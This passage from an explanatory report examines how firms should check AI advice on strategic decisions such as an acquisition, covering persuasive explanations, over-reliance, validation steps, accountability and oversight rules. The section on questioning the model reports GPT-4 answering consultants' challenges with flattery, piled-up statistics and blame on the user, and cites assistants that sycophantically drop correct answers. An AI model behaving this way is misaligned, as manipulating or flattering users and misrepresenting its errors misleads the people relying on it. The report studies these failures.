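LLMs can write such reasons for almost any recommendation, in any tone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course and whether people earned more than a certain amount. It was right in about seven cases out of ten. The 320 participants saw its prediction either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

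None of the explanations measurably changed accuracy, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. Neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style slowed people down without raising reliance any further, perhaps because they found it unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues compared explanations from GPT-4o, which is no longer current, with those from newer models. They expect the newer models to produce similar results but have not tested this on people.

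Developers could instead train a model to write explanations that lead readers to the right decision. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which 693 people judged whether texts were written by a person or an AI, with explanations from four differently trained models. Everyone saw explanations, so the trial can show how different ways of writing them compare, but not whether people would do as well without any.

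### When the reader can check the answer

Some explanations help. *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the AI's judgement. Factory workers checked electronic products for defects 9,600 times, and radiologists assessed chest X-rays 5,650 times. Workers who saw heatmaps performed 7.7 percentage points better than those who saw only the AI's judgement, and radiologists who saw them performed 4.7 points better.

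This may be partly because these participants were experts doing their usual kind of work, unlike most of those described so far. The explanation also gave them something to check. A worker who sees a coloured patch on a circuit board can look for a scratch at that spot, which is faster than searching the whole board. If there is nothing there, the AI is probably wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly varied how much effort it took to check an AI's answers. In five studies, 731 participants had to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to follow, people accepted fewer wrong answers than when they saw the answer alone. Explanations that took more work to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong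 answers when the reward for a right one was larger. The researchers conclude that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort, so blind trust is not inevitable.

One can write this as a rule. Let $p$ be the chance, in the reader's opinion, that the advice is wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on wrong advice, $d$ the share of errors that a check would catch and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

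$$p\,d\,L>c$$

Suppose an analyst at the pump maker thinks a sales forecast has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that an error would cost €20,000. Rebuilding the forecast would catch any error, but it would cost €2,500 in working time and save only €2,000 on average, so the analyst accepts the forecast unchecked. If the explanation lists the three figures on which the forecast depends, with their page numbers in the accounts, the analyst can check them for €300. Even if this check catches only 80 per cent of errors, it saves €1,600 on average, so it is worth doing.

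A fluent explanation that contains nothing the reader can check may lower the reader's estimate of $p$ without reducing the cost of checking. If the analyst now believes that the chance of an error is 2 per cent, a perfect check seems to have an expected benefit of only €400. The analyst would then skip a check costing €500, although the real chance of an error is still 10 per cent and the expected benefit is €2,000.

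This would explain much of the conflicting evidence. The highlighted words in Bansal and colleagues' experiment saved little effort, because judging a review took only about 17 seconds anyway. A reader told that the AI predicted a high income because someone has a degree and is married still has no way to check the income. Alufaisan and colleagues note that the two earlier studies in which explanations helped used pictures of food and the text of hotel reviews, whereas those that found no benefit used data such as loan records and apartment features. A picture or a sentence is easier to check than a weight in a formula, although the hotel study is also one of those in which the AI did better alone.

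*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a newer experiment with LSAT questions, found a much larger benefit. People who saw an LLM's explanation answered 72.5 per cent correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its answer. The model alone got 60 per cent right. People who saw the explanation followed 89.2 per cent of its right answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, both the highest rates in the experiment. This fits well with the idea that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer, because a reader can compare each step of a logical argument with the text of the question.

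However, people reached only 55.5 per cent with expert-written explanations in the same experiment, and the short arguments in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task had not clearly helped. If ease of checking alone explained the result, a good expert explanation should have worked too. Perhaps the LLM's mistakes were easier to see in its own reasoning than in an argument someone else had written for the same answer. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since the published test statistics imply only about 80 to 90 participants in total.

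The results from Tapestry and the bread shop don't fit the idea that explanations help by letting people check advice either. People there could easily check the calculation, yet they accepted good advice less often. However, reproducing a calculation is different from checking whether its answer is right. An allocator can confirm that 10.6 is the weighted average of three weeks' sales, but can't know how many handbags customers will buy next week. The idea seems to apply only where people can recognise a right answer once someone points it out.

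Many of the claims behind an acquisition are forecasts, which the board can't check before it decides. Directors can confirm in minutes that the competitor's sales grew by 8 per cent, if the explanation cites the page, but not that the combined sales team will win new customers, because that outcome lies years ahead. A written explanation usually presents both claims with the same confidence, and directors who have confirmed the first may feel more certain of the second. The person preparing the board paper could mark which claims someone has checked and which are forecasts.

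### Showing past results instead of reasons

A firm can also show people how the AI's advice has turned out. In the bread experiment, another group saw the algorithm's running profit beside their own. Their trust averaged 4.84 out of 7, higher than in any group given explanations. They followed the algorithm in 48.2 per cent of rounds, clearly more often than people who learned how it calculates, but not clearly more often than those who learned nothing specific. The researchers recruited this group four months after the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

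*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* compared interpretability with outcome feedback in one experiment. In a prediction task, people could see how the model worked, find out how its predictions had turned out, or both. Outcome feedback raised trust more, and more reliably, than interpretability, which produced no robust gain. Both had at most a minimal effect on how well people predicted.

Knowledge at Wharton describes what appears to be the same research. It measured trust by what people did with the advice, using the formula

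$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means that someone ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted its estimate. Some participants moved past the AI's estimate. For example, someone who raises their estimate of an event's chance from 25 to 75 per cent after seeing the AI's estimate of 50 has a weight of 2. Others stopped trusting the AI after a single failure. People can misread an AI's track record as well as its explanations, which may be why more trust improved their predictions so little.

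Two field experiments on inventory orders, reported in *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?*, had better results. They suggest that managers ordered better when they saw how well an algorithm had performed, whether the information was positive or negative. The benefit of negative information is encouraging because it is hard to explain by greater obedience to the algorithm alone. Managers who order stock every week may also benefit more from this information than participants in a short experiment.

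The pump maker can keep a record of this kind only for its smaller, recurring forecasts, such as customer losses after a price rise, and it should show the directors the errors as well as the successes. The directors can then use the record to judge how far to trust the next forecast of that kind. The record is not evidence about the €120 million purchase as a whole, because a system that predicts customer losses well may still judge a company's value poorly.

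## How can a firm check a recommendation against its own circumstances?

Before the pump maker's board acts on the recommendation to buy, it needs to check the advice against the firm's present circumstances and purpose. This check, called contextual validation, is different from testing how accurate a model is on average.

Suppose a model has judged 500 past acquisitions and was right about 400 of them, or 80 per cent. In 50 of those deals, the target relied on one customer for more than a third of its sales, and the model was right about only 20 of these, or 40 per cent. The overall rate is still high because the model was right about 380 of the other 450. If the pump maker's competitor also relies this heavily on one customer, the relevant figure is 40 per cent, even though a vendor can accurately quote 80 per cent for all the deals.

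A recommendation can also be unreliable if the model was built under different conditions or for a different purpose. A model fitted when companies could borrow at 2 per cent may overvalue acquisition targets when borrowing costs 6 per cent. A model that ranks 300 companies well enough for a first look may still estimate the value of a single company poorly.

The term "contextual validation" has no settled definition. Medical researchers use "external validation" for testing a model on patients from outside the place where it was developed, and bank supervisors ask whether a model is fit for its purpose. Official standards do not provide a definition either. In *Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance*, Alibašić (2026) compares the European Union's AI Act with two widely used voluntary standards and concludes that all three regulate the AI system, but not how its output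 and human judgement combine into a decision.

Some of the clearest evidence that local testing matters comes from hospitals. Epic, an American supplier of medical records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When comparing a stay with sepsis to one without, the model scored the sepsis stay higher 63 per cent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, and guessing would achieve 50. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model to their own patients before using it, which also supports testing it locally.

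### Eight steps for the acquisition

The pump maker could check the recommendation to buy its competitor in eight steps. In the table, stopping means pausing the purchase until someone has resolved the problem.

| Step | Who does it | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| Record human judgements before showing the AI's | The company secretary collects them | Half the directors or more value the competitor below €120m |
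| Trace the data and their dates | A finance analyst | An important figure has no source, or predates a known change |
| Compare the case with those behind the model | Whoever built or bought the system, with a factory manager | The model has seen few or no similar companies |
| List the premises and confirm each one | The head of the deal lists them, and a named person confirms each | A premise is false, or nobody can confirm it |
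| Rerun the question in altered forms | An analyst outside the deal team | The advice changes when it shouldn't, or fails to change when it should |
| Organise dissent | Two people with nothing to gain from the deal | The deal team can't answer an objection with evidence |
| Commit in stages | The finance director negotiates the stages | A stage misses its target |
| Set the events that reopen the decision | The board sets them, and the financial controller watches for them | One of them happens |

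Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. Some steps have experimental support, mostly from small tasks, and others are only established good practice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If directors write down a view and a price before they open the AI's report, their judgement stays independent of it and they have to think through the case themselves.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such measures reduce over-reliance. They asked 199 people to swap an ingredient in a meal for one lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation or a confidence level. Others had to decide before they saw it, wait for it, or click to ask for it. People who had to decide, wait or ask followed fewer wrong suggestions than those given explanations, though some over-reliance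 remained.

The main comparison pools the three designs, so it is weaker evidence for deciding first than for slowing people down in general. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. Directors may enjoy that more than the average participant, but they have less time. A chief executive can expect complaints about this step, but complaints are not a sign that it has failed.

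The board can also compare the written valuations with the AI's later. If seven directors give figures between €90 million and €110 million and the AI gives €135 million, the board has a gap of at least €25 million to explain. If the directors had read the report first, most might have written down something near €135 million.

### Data, dates and comparable cases

The analyst who traces the data should write down where each important figure came from, what period it covers and when someone entered it. The competitor's published accounts may describe a year that ended nine months ago. If the competitor's largest customer decided last month to leave, the forecast can be wrong even if every sales figure in the report is correct. With an LLM, the analyst should also check whether each figure came from a document the firm supplied, from a web search or from neither. If it came from neither, the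 model could have taken it from old training data or made it up.

Bank supervisors have long expected banks to check that data are relevant as well as accurate. No trial seems to have measured how much better companies decide when they trace their data, but the check takes an analyst a few days.

To compare its own case with the past cases behind a predictive model, a firm needs a description of the model's training data. The model's owner should be able to say how many of the companies in the data made pumps, how large they were and how many depended on one customer. A factory manager should help choose which features to compare, because a data scientist may not know that a pump for drinking water and one for acid have little in common. An LLM's training data are too large and too secret for this, so the analyst can only ask the LLM which past deals support its advice, then check whether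 those deals happened and resemble this one. The LLM may not have used the deals it names, but if it can't name a comparable one, the board should give its forecast less weight.

### Premises that someone can confirm

A recommendation to buy depends on claims that must all be true. At the pump maker, these might be that the largest customer will stay, that the factories can save €6 million a year, that the competitor's engineers won't resign, that no regulator will object and that the firm can borrow at 5 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, all five hold with a probability of only

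$$0.9^5\approx 59\%$$

The firm should assign each premise to the person best placed to check it. The sales director can ask about the customer, the factory managers can estimate the savings and the bank can quote an interest rate. A named person is better than a committee because committee members may each assume that someone else has checked. Nobody can confirm that the engineers will stay, but the firm can offer them contracts and make the purchase conditional on their signing.

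McGrath and MacMillan (1995), in *Discovery-Driven Planning*, recommended a similar checklist for new ventures, with milestones for testing each assumption. They illustrated it with Euro Disney, where Disney had carried over assumptions about visitors from its other parks. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on illustrative cases rather than a comparison of firms that did and didn't keep such a list.

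### Why questioning the model is a poor test

When Boston Consulting Group consultants checked an LLM's advice by asking it to justify itself, its arguments became more forceful. This happened in the study mentioned earlier, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* by Randazzo and colleagues. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, as Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

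When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support its first answer. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same conclusion. Some replies apologised for errors but called them minor, and one blamed the user, suggesting that they had not provided any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that so much unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to give up their own expert judgement.

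Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Stackpole reports 244. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate the output, so they may be a subset of the 244.

Downes objects that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer, in which case defending one's recommendation is reasonable. The model's age is a real limitation. The second objection is weaker if, as seems likely, the task is the one several of the same researchers used in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They designed that task to have a right answer, which people could find only by combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. Still, a count of persuasive tactics does not measure how many consultants ended up with a worse recommendation than they would have reached by checking elsewhere.

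By contrast, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user merely asked if they were sure. Whether an LLM defends its answer or gives way may therefore depend on its training and on how the user challenges it. The board can learn little from either reaction about whether the answer was right.

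The researchers suggest checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral answers and using other AI systems as "judge agents" to criticise the output. Checking outside the chat is the safest of these. A judge agent has given no earlier answer that could bias its criticism, but if it is built on a similar model, it may have the same preferences and gaps.

### Rerunning the question

A better test is to change one input at a time, as with counterfactuals, and run each version several times. In a new session the model has no earlier answer in front of it, and the analyst can compare the recommendations without judging how persuasive they sound. The results might look like this:

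| Version of the question | Runs that recommend buying, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 |
| "Don't buy" listed before "buy" | 8 |
| The competitor's largest customer has left | 9 |
| The pump maker already has heavy debts | 9 |

The order of the options makes no clear difference, which is reassuring. But losing the largest customer and having heavy debts should both make the purchase less attractive, yet neither changes the advice. The LLM may favour acquisitions whatever the company's circumstances, much as the models in the study by Romasanta and colleagues favoured the same fashionable strategies for different companies. If so, the board should ignore the recommendation, though it may still use facts from the report that someone has checked.

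The order in which options appear can strongly affect an AI's judgement. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT judge pairs of answers to 80 questions. They could make a weaker model beat ChatGPT's own answers on 66 of the questions by changing the order of the answers. Newer models may be less sensitive to order, but a firm can test this on its own question in an hour.

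The analyst should also ask, in a separate session, for the strongest case against the purchase. The answer is useful if it raises a fact or premise that the first report left out, such as a pension deficit, which someone can then look up in the accounts.

### Dissent and "effective challenge"

Experiments on groups support assigning people to object. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups work on a business case. In some groups, one half attacked the other half's recommendations or argued for a plan based on opposite assumptions. Judges rated these groups' recommendations higher than those of groups that simply sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again, so assigning people to object, like deciding first, may be unpopular.

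It may also matter whether the critic actually disagrees with the recommendation. Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one playing a role. If the sales director already doubts the deal, the board should hear those doubts before it appoints a devil's advocate.

American bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism that can lead to changes. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk, the harm that can come from decisions based on wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explains that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. An adviser whose fee depends on completing the purchase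 has the wrong incentives. A retired lawyer on the board may lack the competence to question a sales forecast, and a junior analyst who finds a serious error may lack the influence to stop anything.

The 2011 guidance distinguishes a model that contains errors from one that people misuse or misunderstand. Contextual validation is mainly about misuse. The guidance also covers cases where a bank can't test a model properly, for instance because it lacks data. A firm considering an acquisition is nearly always in this position. Under the guidance, senior managers should then know about the model's limitations, and the bank should consider restricting the model's use or relying on other methods as well.

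Having reviewers is not enough. In January 2012, less than a year after the guidance, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of a trading portfolio, which went on to lose about $6 billion. According to the bank's own report on the losses (2013), staff filled in the model's spreadsheets by hand, one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, and the reviewers had been under pressure to approve the model quickly. The reviewers probably had too little influence, even if they were competent.

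In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and describes it in terms of expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. It supports contextual validation more directly than the old guidance did, noting that similar models can present different risks at two banks and that even a sound model with accurate outputs can be very risky if a bank misapplies it. It is also less demanding. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the new guidance lets the timing vary. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

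The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover an LLM's advice on an acquisition, even at a large bank. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes these systems as novel and rapidly evolving, and announces that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use them.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly fills the gap with a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI. The OCC advises examiners to focus on what would happen if a system failed rather than on how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, an LLM's advice on a €120 million purchase deserves close scrutiny even though the LLM only writes text.

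According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that testing a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or someone changes the model or the prompts. A firm that tested an LLM's advice in spring should therefore repeat the test if it asks again in autumn. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The pump maker is not a bank and does not have to follow the framework, but the three conditions for effective challenge are a good way to choose who should argue against the deal.

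### Stages and reopening events

Private facts about a company often come out only after someone has started to buy it, so a firm benefits from committing money gradually. The pump maker could first sign a joint sales agreement with the competitor, or buy it but keep the factories separate for a year. It could also make part of the price depend on later events (an earn-out).

In the earlier example, the system valued the competitor at €135 million. By the same formula, losing the largest customer would reduce the value to €117 million. Suppose the seller accepts €110 million now and another €12 million in two years if the customer is still buying.

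| | Customer stays | Customer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the competitor | €135m | €117m |
| Gain at a fixed price of €120m | +€15m | −€3m |
| Gain with the earn-out | +€13m | +€7m |

Paying in stages leaves the pump maker €2 million worse off if all goes well and €10 million better off if the customer leaves. It also has other disadvantages, since a rival may offer the full price at once and the seller may manipulate the figure that the later payment depends on. Venture capitalists commonly invest in rounds, but that doesn't show how much staging improves acquisition decisions.

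Before it signs, the board should decide which events would make it reconsider, because people find it hard to abandon a choice they have made themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had business students divide research money between parts of a company. Those who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the same choice from someone else. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people were less likely to persist with a failing choice if they had set minimum targets in advance. The participants were not directors and the money was imaginary, but both results are directly relevant to this step.

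For the pump maker, suitable events might be the largest customer giving notice, the estimated savings falling below €4.3 million (where the recommendation would reverse), or the cost of borrowing rising by a percentage point. The controller can tell whether each of these has happened. "Market conditions deteriorate" is too vague, because the chief executive can always argue that they haven't.

### Zillow's house purchases

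From 2018 the American property website Zillow bought houses, made light repairs and resold them. To decide what to offer, it had to forecast what each house would sell for three to six months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to its November 2021 letter to shareholders. In the same letter it reported that it had reduced the value of its houses by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 it held at the end of the quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to receive. It also announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. The business lost $881 million in 2021, according to Zillow's annual report.

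Zillow's forecasts were partly to blame. Its management told shareholders that house prices were far less predictable than it had expected, and that it had made errors in both directions. In the spring, prices rose faster than forecast and Zillow earned more than it planned. Those extra profits were also a sign that the forecasts were unreliable, so a firm that reopens a decision only after losses would have missed the warning.

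Zillow's Zestimate, an estimate of what a house is worth today, had a median error of about 2 per cent for houses on the market. But an accurate estimate of today's price does not guarantee an accurate forecast of the price in six months. Sellers can also refuse an offer. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000 and a model values them at $380,000 and $420,000. If Zillow offers those amounts, the owner of the first house will probably refuse and the owner of the second will accept, so Zillow would overpay even though the model is right on average. The same can happen in a takeover, where the bidder who overestimates the target most is likely to win.

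Other problems had little to do with the model. Zillow's managers chose to buy about two and a half times as many houses as in the previous quarter, before they knew how the earlier ones would sell. The company lacked workers and materials for repairs, and in October it stopped making new offers because of the backlog. Repair delays postpone a sale and make the price harder to forecast. In a lawsuit, shareholders alleged that Zillow had offered more than its algorithm's prices to buy more houses. If so, human overrides caused part of the overpayment, but the company's filings do not separate these causes.

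The market alone can't explain Zillow's loss, since Opendoor, a rival with the same business, reported a gross profit of about $200 million for the same quarter. But Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, when the housing market turned, so its better result in 2021 doesn't prove it had solved the problem. Whatever caused the errors, Zillow would have lost less if it had limited purchases until earlier houses sold.

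### What a check is worth

Checking a recommendation takes time from managers who have little to spare. Fascinari and English (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Technology Management*, describe this as a paradox because AI is supposed to free up managers' attention, but they then have to use that attention to verify its output. A firm therefore needs to know when a check is worth the time.

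The earlier rule was that a check is worthwhile when $p\,d\,L$, the chance of wrong advice times the share of errors caught times the loss, exceeds its cost $c$. But a check can also raise a false alarm and make the firm give up a good deal. If $f$ is the chance of a false alarm when the advice is right and $G$ is the gain forgone, the net value of the check is

$$p\,d\,L-(1-p)\,f\,G-c$$

Suppose a company is considering an acquisition on an AI system's advice. There is a 15 per cent chance that a local fact makes the advice wrong, which would cost $30 million. The check catches 60 per cent of such errors, raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, forgoing $5 million each time, and costs $0.4 million. In millions of dollars, its value is

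$$0.15\times0.6\times30-0.85\times0.1\times5-0.4=2.7-0.425-0.4=1.875$$

The check is worth $1.875 million on average, nearly five times its cost. The table compares this decision with one a tenth of the size and with one that the company can reverse after losing $6 million.

| Decision | Losses avoided | Gains forgone | Cost of check | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | $2,700,000 | $425,000 | $400,000 | +$1,875,000 |
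| One-tenth of the size | $270,000 | $42,500 | $400,000 | −$172,500 |
| Same size, but reversible | $540,000 | $425,000 | $400,000 | −$285,000 |

The check costs more than the losses it would prevent in the small decision. If the decision is reversible, the company can often let the mistake happen and undo it. With the other figures unchanged, the check is worth its cost only if the possible loss exceeds about $9.2 million. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists a decision's consequences and reversibility among the factors bank examiners may consider, so examiners may apply similar reasoning.

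A board can't know these probabilities exactly for an acquisition, but it often doesn't need to. If the other figures stay the same, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a decisive local fact is above about 5 per cent. Directors who can't agree whether that chance is 10 or 30 per cent can still agree to make the check. They should also ask whether they would act on a bad result, because a check that can't change the decision has no benefit.

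Each further check adds less to the expected result because fewer mistakes are left to catch. If the advice passes the first check, a second that is just as good and has independent errors adds about $0.37 million, but a third would reduce the expected result by about $0.2 million. Most of the eight steps cost far less than $0.4 million, so the pump maker could reasonably take them all. It should start with the cheap ones that could stop the deal at once, such as a phone call to the competitor's largest customer, if the seller allows it.

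## Who answers for the decision, and what must be recorded?

Suppose the pump maker buys its competitor for €120 million, and two years later the largest customer has left and the savings have not appeared. The owners want to know who is responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. The analyst was responsible for a task, the sales forecast. The chief executive is answerable for the result, because the owners may demand an explanation and judge it. Someone is legally liable only if a court can punish them or make them pay. A court may find nobody liable here, because careful directors can still make a bad purchase.

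Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relationship between someone who must explain their conduct and a forum that can question them. This means asking who must answer, to whom, for what conduct and with what consequences. Authority is separate, since a person may have the authority to approve a purchase but know little about it, or have to answer for a process they had no power to change. An LLM can write an explanation on request, but it can't lose a job or pay damages.

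Combining human and AI judgements makes it harder to ensure that the person who answers for a decision knew enough to judge it. A chief executive may sign a board paper without being able to assess the forecast in it, and the LLM's developer never saw the question. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the European Union's AI Act, distinguishes the provider, which develops the system and states its intended purpose, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The pump maker is a deployer, and the developer of a general-purpose LLM can fairly reply that it never offered a tool for valuing pump makers.

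When a committee makes a decision, there may be nobody responsible for the AI's part in it. Seven directors can each defend their own vote while none of them can defend the AI's €135 million valuation, which most of them relied on. The board could make one person, perhaps the finance director, responsible for the AI's part. That person need not understand how the model works internally, but should know what data it had, which premises its answer depends on and how the firm tested the model.

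### Caveats that never reach the board

Even an executive who reads everything they are given may lack the grounds for a decision. Hill offers an as yet untested theory of how this happens. Suppose the analyst writes that the purchase pays if the largest customer stays and the factories save at least €4.3 million a year, and adds that her confidence is moderate. An LLM summarises this as "the purchase pays under the main assumptions". A manager preparing the board paper then writes that "the analysis supports the purchase". Each sentence is a reasonable summary of the one before, but the directors never learn of the two conditions.

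Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". It leaves a gap between the grounds that would justify the commitment and those that the person approving it can find, understand and challenge. He calls this the "formation–authorisation gap".

Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses could add up. If a report goes through three rewrites, and each keeps any given caveat 80 per cent of the time, the chance that both of the analyst's conditions reach the board is

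$$(0.8^3)^2\approx 26\%$$

if the losses are independent. Even if each rewrite keeps 95 per cent of the caveats, both conditions arrive only about 74 per cent of the time.

One page is enough to state both conditions, and they can be hard to find in a 60-page paper. A more explainable model would not necessarily help, because the caveats can be lost after the model has produced its output. A board can have adequate grounds for using a model that nobody can explain, provided that the directors receive its test results and known limits.

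Hill acknowledges that companies lost caveats in this way long before AI, but he thinks AI could make it worse by producing more summaries, faster, that look complete. That is plausible, though an LLM may also keep caveats that a hurried manager would cut. Hill proposes experiments that hold the analysis constant and vary whether the caveats survive, along with other conditions such as whether anyone independent challenges the recommendation. If the gap adds no predictive power to ordinary measures of a good decision process, he would regard his theory as only a useful synthesis.

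A firm can run a simple version of this test. Before the vote, each director writes down the conditions on which the recommendation depends, and the company secretary compares the answers with the analyst's original. If most directors can't name the conditions, another signature will not help. The firm could also send the board the caveats in the analyst's own words, so that no one rewrites them.

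### Blame for the nearest person

When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the operator closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators still got much of the blame.

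In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case fits the pattern because the nearest person was charged and the company was not, but it also complicates the pattern because both were at fault. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had given her a task people do badly, and the investigators found that it had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about the complacency that automation produces.

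Chief executives have more control than plant operators. They choose which AI system to buy, set the deadline for the report and can refuse to sign it, so it is often fair to blame them. The people in a firm who most resemble Elish's operators are lower-ranking staff, such as the analyst who typed the prompt. Executives can also shift blame onto the AI, as the delegators among the 140 American executives described earlier may have hoped to do. A board can guard against unfair blame and blame-shifting by asking, before the decision, whether each person who will have to answer for part of it has the information and power to change that part.

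### Oversight that people cannot perform

Laws and company policies often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that they fail in two ways. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Second, the policies lend legitimacy to poor systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision.

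Much of the evidence on over-reliance supports Green's first claim, including the finding that recruiters took less care when their AI was better. But people sometimes improve on a system. The car-parts merchants who corrected sales forecasts raised profits, and physical therapists made an AI's assessments more accurate. Green's evidence also concerns governments, which make thousands of similar decisions about people who can't go elsewhere. A board, by contrast, has weeks to consider one acquisition and may have information the AI lacks.

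His second claim applies, with little change, to companies. Being told that the board reviewed a decision can reassure owners and lenders whether or not the directors were able to find anything wrong with it.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before it starts. He does not argue for letting algorithms decide without oversight. A company has no public to consult, but it can ask for the same evidence.

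Mantri and Sasikumar, in *Trustworthy Hybrid Decision–Making*, propose separate evaluations of the AI, the way it presents its output to people, and the results in live use. The division is sensible because a system can pass the first test and fail the other two. The support for the framework is thin. Ten experts rated its usefulness 3.8 out of 5 on average, and although Mantri and Sasikumar claim in the abstract that the hybrid approach is more accurate than people or AI alone, they report no accuracy results.

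A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many the overseer catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that sometimes add a weapon to the image of a harmless bag. A lender could slip 20 wrong recommendations into a loan officer's queue and stop any the officer missed before they took effect. If the officer caught 12, the true catch rate would likely be between about 36 and 81 per cent. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the officer falls well short of catching every error.

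A board can't practise on 20 acquisitions, but in an afternoon it could give its directors a past or invented case with a missing caveat or an outdated figure and see who asks about it. If nobody does, the firm learns that its final check is weak.

### Rules that protect individuals

Most strategic decisions fall outside the new laws on AI, which mainly protect individuals. Under these laws, a board may ask an LLM whether to enter a market, buy a competitor or move capital between divisions without having to explain the decision to anyone. This changes once a decision affects particular people, such as employees or borrowers. The laws don't cover the pump maker's purchase of its competitor when the board votes, but they do apply if managers later use AI to choose which of the competitor's engineers to dismiss.

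The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's Annex III lists high-risk areas such as recruitment and workforce management, creditworthiness, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The annex does not list mergers or market entry.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it. This partly addresses Green's criticism, but Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

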